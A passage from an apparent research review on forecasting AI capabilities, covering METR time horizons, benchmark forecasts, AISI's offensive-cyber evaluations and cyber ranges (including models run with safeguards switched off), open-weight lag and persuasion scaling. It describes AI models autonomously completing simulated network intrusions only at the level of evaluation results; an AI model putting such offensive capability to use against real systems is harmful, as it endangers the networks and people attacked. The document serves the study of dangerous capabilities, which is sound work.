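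The results suggest how a ladder forecast of a horizon might work. If errors are independent and the error rate per step halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the horizon roughly doubles each time and would follow a straight line on a log-log plot, which is easy to extend. The same arithmetic explains how horizons can grow exponentially while scores on short tests seem to level off.

Long-horizon performance is harder to predict from small models because accuracy per step didn't stay constant over the task, and because later training changed the horizon far more than model size did. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 steps in a single turn, whereas the best model without reasoning lasted fewer than 15 turns of one step each. Small models often gain little from reasoning, so their results might not show how much a large model will gain.

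No published study appears to have trained a ladder of models of increasing size, given them all the same later training, and forecast performance on tasks that take people hours. The experiments on swapping objects and on combining skills controlled for size but used short artificial problems. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of stronger agents from weaker ones, but their models came from different developers, and they needed the stronger models' scores on other benchmarks.

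Such a study looks feasible, because a time horizon avoids scores stuck at zero. METR's tasks take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours, so even a weak model can have a horizon of a few seconds or minutes. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the ladder models' horizons were all between 2 and 30 minutes, a straight-line forecast would probably be too high.

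### Forecasts and outcomes

The main forecasts of agent performance used release dates instead of small models. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) fitted a line from release date to a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and then a sigmoid from that rating to the benchmark score. In tests on past results from ordinary benchmarks, the method's typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. Predicting score directly from date gave an error of 12.5 points, and using training compute instead of date to predict the rating gave 19.7. Release date probably did better than compute because it also reflects improvements in training methods.

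One study made two forecasts for January 2026, one for models in a simple setup and one for models in the best setup anyone had found. The setup made a large difference even for a single model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the study's simple setup and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
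| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.73 | no forecast |

SWE-bench Verified has the clearest outcome. The best score at about that time was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's audit of the test. The forecast for the best setup was about 6 points too high, which is well within the method's past error. Flawed problems in the test may explain part of the overestimate, because the team used a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100%.

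RE-Bench shows how much such a forecast can depend on the exact date. Claude Opus 4.5 came out before January 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 just after it. On the four RE-Bench tasks in METR's set that Opus 4.5 hadn't mastered, the average success rate was 25% for Opus 4.5 and about 97% for Opus 4.6. These are pass rates, so they can't be compared directly with the forecast of 0.73, whose scale has an estimated maximum of 1.67. But a smooth line through release dates can't predict a jump between two models released 2.5 months apart.

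Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, possibly to an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

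The 12-hour estimate was weak evidence by itself, because its 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours contained the whole January range. Cotra gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the suite's 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

By November, the best public result was 27 hours, close to the January median and far below Cotra's revised guess of 100 hours. But the November figure includes harder tasks, while the revised guess was about tasks like those in the old suite, so the result doesn't show that the January forecast was right. If the figures were comparable, the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would be only a little more than one doubling in nine months, whereas METR estimates one every 3.6 months. Horizons from different sets of tasks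 aren't safely comparable, so even a one-year forecast is hard to score.

The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* forecast in early 2026 that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute. The November doubling time still amounted to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

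The longest time horizon estimates are based on very little data. Time Horizon 1.1 had 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and 31 of them would take people 8 hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It described measurements above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable.

A handful of tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done so well on RE-Bench. METR found no sign that it had memorised the answers. Moving from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Changes like these, which raised the horizons of later models and lowered those of earlier ones, shortened the estimated doubling time for models since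 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Human completion times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4. The times for the tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

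The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

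An error in measured task length that grows with the length of the task would change the slope of the horizon trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If METR did, the long tasks look shorter than they should, and horizons have grown faster than METR reports.

Adding long tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

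Cotra also questions whether time horizons still work as a measure for tasks that take weeks. People routinely divide a month-long software project into parts, whereas they can't usefully divide the work of debugging one failing test. If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size by splitting them up, and progress might suddenly become faster than the trend predicts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. Planning would then be the limiting skill, and the experiments that vary model size don't measure it.

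### Work without an automatic check

METR's main tasks have clear goals, and a program scores the results. Developers can use the same kind of check as a reward in reinforcement learning, so models should improve fastest on these tasks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration all focus on programming and mathematics.

The November update added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the evidence suggests that progress on these tasks lags but has not stopped. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)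 reports that none of the six models tried on Epoch AI's own work tasks met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Scoring the same work more strictly also lowers the results. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program might pass every test and still need a lot of repair to be usable.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80% success, Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

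Those ratios probably overstate the gap. Naam derived the benchmark horizons from a general capability index instead of measuring them directly. Naam also acknowledges the criticism that some real requests may be impossible. If a fifth of requests fail regardless of length, success can't rise above 80%, and the 80% horizon shrinks almost to nothing even for a very capable model. But even a much smaller gap would matter to a developer who wants to know when a model could do a day's real work, and nobody has shown that the gap stays constant as models improve.

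## Cyber-offence, with persuasion as a comparison

Offensive cyber ability means finding weaknesses in computer systems and using them to break in. Researchers test it with exam questions, with short self-contained exercises and with simulated intrusions into whole networks. The properties that make other tasks easy or hard to forecast suggest a different capability curve for each:

| Test | Properties that matter most | Expected curve |
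|---|---|---|
| Exam questions about security | Memorised facts of varying rarity | Smooth |
| Self-contained exercises | All-or-nothing scoring, programming skill, use of tools | Smooth for the average of many exercises, flat and then steep for the hardest |
| Simulated intrusions | Many dependent steps, reinforcement learning, large token budgets | Near zero for a long time, then steep |

The evidence from exam questions fits this, since WMDP scores tend to rise with general capability. But a model can answer security questions well and still be unable to carry out an attack, so evaluators now rely mostly on tests in which the model has to act.

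### Self-contained exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must exploit a weakness in a small test system to reach a hidden piece of text, called a flag. It passes only if it finds the flag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts these exercises into four levels by how much experience a person would need to solve them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes steady progress on apprentice-level cyber tasks, which suit people with one to three years' experience. The best models' success rate on these tasks rose from less than 9% in late 2023 to about 50% in 2025. Expert-level tasks typically require ten years' experience, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them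 73% of the time.

In early 2025, expert-level scores were all zero and gave forecasters no sign of progress, but apprentice-level scores were already climbing. That rise suggested that scores on the harder exercises would follow, but not when. The two levels aren't strictly comparable, because models had up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the lower levels and up to 50 million at the higher ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that another evaluator, Irregular, saw a similar rise on its own hard exercises, from almost zero to roughly 60%.

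The scaffold, meaning the software that lets a model run commands and use tools, also affects the score. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. A forecast that assumes a fixed scaffold leaves out such gains.

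### Cyber time horizons

AISI also applies METR's time-horizon method to its exercises in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. The main measure is the 80% horizon with at most 2.5 million tokens per task, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model was left out, so the trend didn't depend on one unusual result. But AISI warned that its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

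The warning was justified, because Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at a doubling time of 8 months, or to about an hour and a half at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time on cyber tasks, so starting from its horizon exaggerates the gap somewhat.

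Six tasks are too few to show how far above the trend the two models were. A model that reliably solves 80% of the tasks that take experts about eight hours, and never solves the other 20%, would have a 26% chance (0.8^6) of solving all six in a random sample. Repeating the same six tasks wouldn't distinguish it from a model that can solve every such task. The longest task takes 12 hours, so the suite also can't show where the models' success starts to fall off. AISI leaves open whether the two models' results are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

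Lyptus Research, a non-profit group, independently found growth rates similar to AISI's when it tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The table compares AISI's results with Lyptus's main results, which are taken from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column is calculated from the doubling times.

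| Series | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |

Both groups found faster growth in the recent period, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks over about the same period. The horizons themselves agree much less well. Sean Peters's *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), the earlier work from which Lyptus grew, put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, whereas AISI put it at over an hour in mid-2025. The two used different tasks, and Peters acknowledged that giving each model only one attempt at a task was a limitation. As with METR's measurements, the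 rate of growth seems more trustworthy than the horizon at any one date.

The token budget can affect a model's measured horizon as much as the choice of model does. In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate. AISI found that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. A fixed limit makes models comparable, but recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low limit probably hides some of the growth. A forecast of a cyber horizon therefore needs to specify how many tokens the model may use.

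### Simulated intrusions

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long series of steps without human help. In 2025, AISI tested models separately on the first three of nine stages in one of its ranges. Models increasingly passed the easiest of the three, but success on the other two stayed low.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to complete the range, finishing in 3 of its 10 attempts.

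The product rule for tasks with many steps gives a rough idea of what to expect. If every step is equally likely to fail and a run ends at its first failure, the average number of completed steps determines how often a model finishes:

| Model | Average steps completed | Complete runs if steps are equally hard | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3 of 10 |

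Both models finished less often than the rule implies. With ten runs each, this could be luck, since a model with a 22% success rate has about a 9% chance of failing ten times in a row. A few unusually hard steps that stopped many runs could also explain it, as could a token limit that ended some runs early. The calculation also shows why partial credit is so useful here. Six more steps on average would be enough to double the expected share of complete runs, and Opus 4.6 scored zero on complete runs even though it was completing half the steps.

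AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. That increase could easily be chance. The later version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Because both versions have the same name, a trend line based on release dates doesn't show the difference between them.

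Strong scores on single exercises don't guarantee success on a cyber range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they must order the tasks or recover from their own errors. Models showed the same pattern on the grade-school maths pairs and on the tasks that mixed common sense with arithmetic.

### The Zero Energy result

By late 2026, AISI had built a much harder range, called Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weak route deliberately left for models to find. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it with their cyber safeguards switched off, and published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table adds times and costs from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’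 the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Complete solutions | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had reviewed the range's design, responded to AISI's result the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC's judgement matters, but its post doesn't add a second measurement.

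Constantin reports, citing AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. That informal forecast was wrong. Scores can go from no solutions to a solution every time in several ways, which have different implications for the next forecast.

Test saturation is a poor explanation. When models reach the top of a test, their scores bunch together and no longer show further progress. This happened on AISI's longest self-contained tasks, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that capture-the-flag exercises may be approaching that point. But Zero Energy was new, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it. Saturation does explain why the pass rate can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, even though time and cost both fell by more than 60% from the first to the second.

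All-or-nothing scoring probably explains part of the jump. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate were below about 76%, it would succeed eleven times in a row less than 5% of the time. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate was 5% and all the steps are equally hard, a rise to 76% means that errors per step fell to about a tenth of their previous level, however many steps the range has. If its true rate was 20%, they fell to about a sixth. Either would be a large improvement, but it could have happened gradually across models between the two, with most of the change in the pass rate coming at the end.

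Alternatively, one obstacle may have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time, in which case the Astra models needed only one new skill. There is some evidence for this, because AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. If a single missing skill caused the failures, a forecaster who averaged performance over the other steps would have had no warning, as with the image generator that kept producing red objects.

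The set-up may also have contributed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, similar to that of an attacker with a foothold in the network. This made the range easier than planned, but it doesn't obviously explain why one model failed and two succeeded.

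Irregular, a second evaluator, also found a large difference between the same models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in real software that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less. So the improvement was real and wasn't limited to one range. It is much less clear whether the underlying ability rose abruptly. Three models are too few to show the shape of a curve, and because AISI can't say how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, scores on the two ranges shouldn't be plotted on one line.

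The result also doesn't show how the models would do against a defended company. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders and responding, and it was smaller than most corporate networks. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. Separate tests would also help forecasters, because the two abilities now combined in one pass-or-fail score may improve at different rates.

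### How closely open-weight models follow

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. If such models trail the frontier by a steady interval, today's best cyber scores predict the capabilities that will be freely available later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Lyptus estimates 5.7 months.

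The lag depends on the test:

| Open-weight model | Similar to, on self-contained exercises | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both open-weight models did worse on the range than their exercise scores would suggest. This is more evidence that the short tests don't determine performance on the long ones, though AISI treats comparisons on ranges as weaker because it has only a few ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The cause matters for forecasting because more practice on security exercises might fix only the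 first problem.

If the lag held, open-weight models would match the April 2026 performance of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions against this kind of inference because its measurements don't show whether open-weight developers will reproduce the recent jumps. The lag also depends on companies' release schedules, so it could change if one developer stopped releasing its weights, even if the relationship between scale and ability stayed the same.

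### Persuasion by model size

These cyber results compare successive releases or models from different developers. None of the series varies model size while holding the training recipe fixed, so we can't tell from them whether small models would have predicted the Zero Energy result. Lyptus's measurements suggest that small models could score above zero in a test that did this, because even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a cyber horizon of about 30 seconds.

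Research on political persuasion has included a controlled comparison of models of different sizes. AISI had people discuss political issues with language models and measured how far their attitudes moved relative to a control group. It gave a set of open models of different sizes identical post-training, which better isolated the effect of scale. Persuasiveness rose with pretraining compute in this set. It also rose with compute among companies' own models, though AISI had to use estimates of their training compute and couldn't control their post-training.

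Several properties of persuasion favour a smooth curve. The score averages many people's attitude shifts, which can be small or large, so it gives partial credit. A conversation can also have some effect without 32 steps all going right, because even a clumsy argument can move someone a little. A small model can therefore score above zero, which gives forecasters scores to extrapolate from.

AISI fitted a straight line to persuasion against the logarithm of compute. On that line, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. If, hypothetically, a tenfold increase added 2 points, a gain of 6 points would take a thousand times the compute. AISI assumed this shape without testing others, and didn't hold back the largest models to see whether the smaller ones predicted their results. So the result shows that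 persuasion rises with scale under a fixed recipe, but not that the rise can be predicted from small models.

Despite this smoother curve, AISI found that training models specifically to persuade raised persuasiveness more than increasing model size did. The training methods included having models imitate persuasive conversations and choosing the replies that another model predicted would be most convincing. Smaller open models trained this way could rival larger, more expensive ones. AISI expects future gains to come more from better post-training than from larger models. A series of models of increasing size with ordinary post-training would not show those gains.

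Trends in the accuracy of models' claims can mislead when extrapolated to models with different post-training. Accuracy improved with scale among the open models with identical post-training, but it varied widely among companies' own models, and some frontier models were no more accurate than much smaller ones. Someone extrapolating from those open models would have expected the largest commercial models to be the most truthful as well as the most persuasive.
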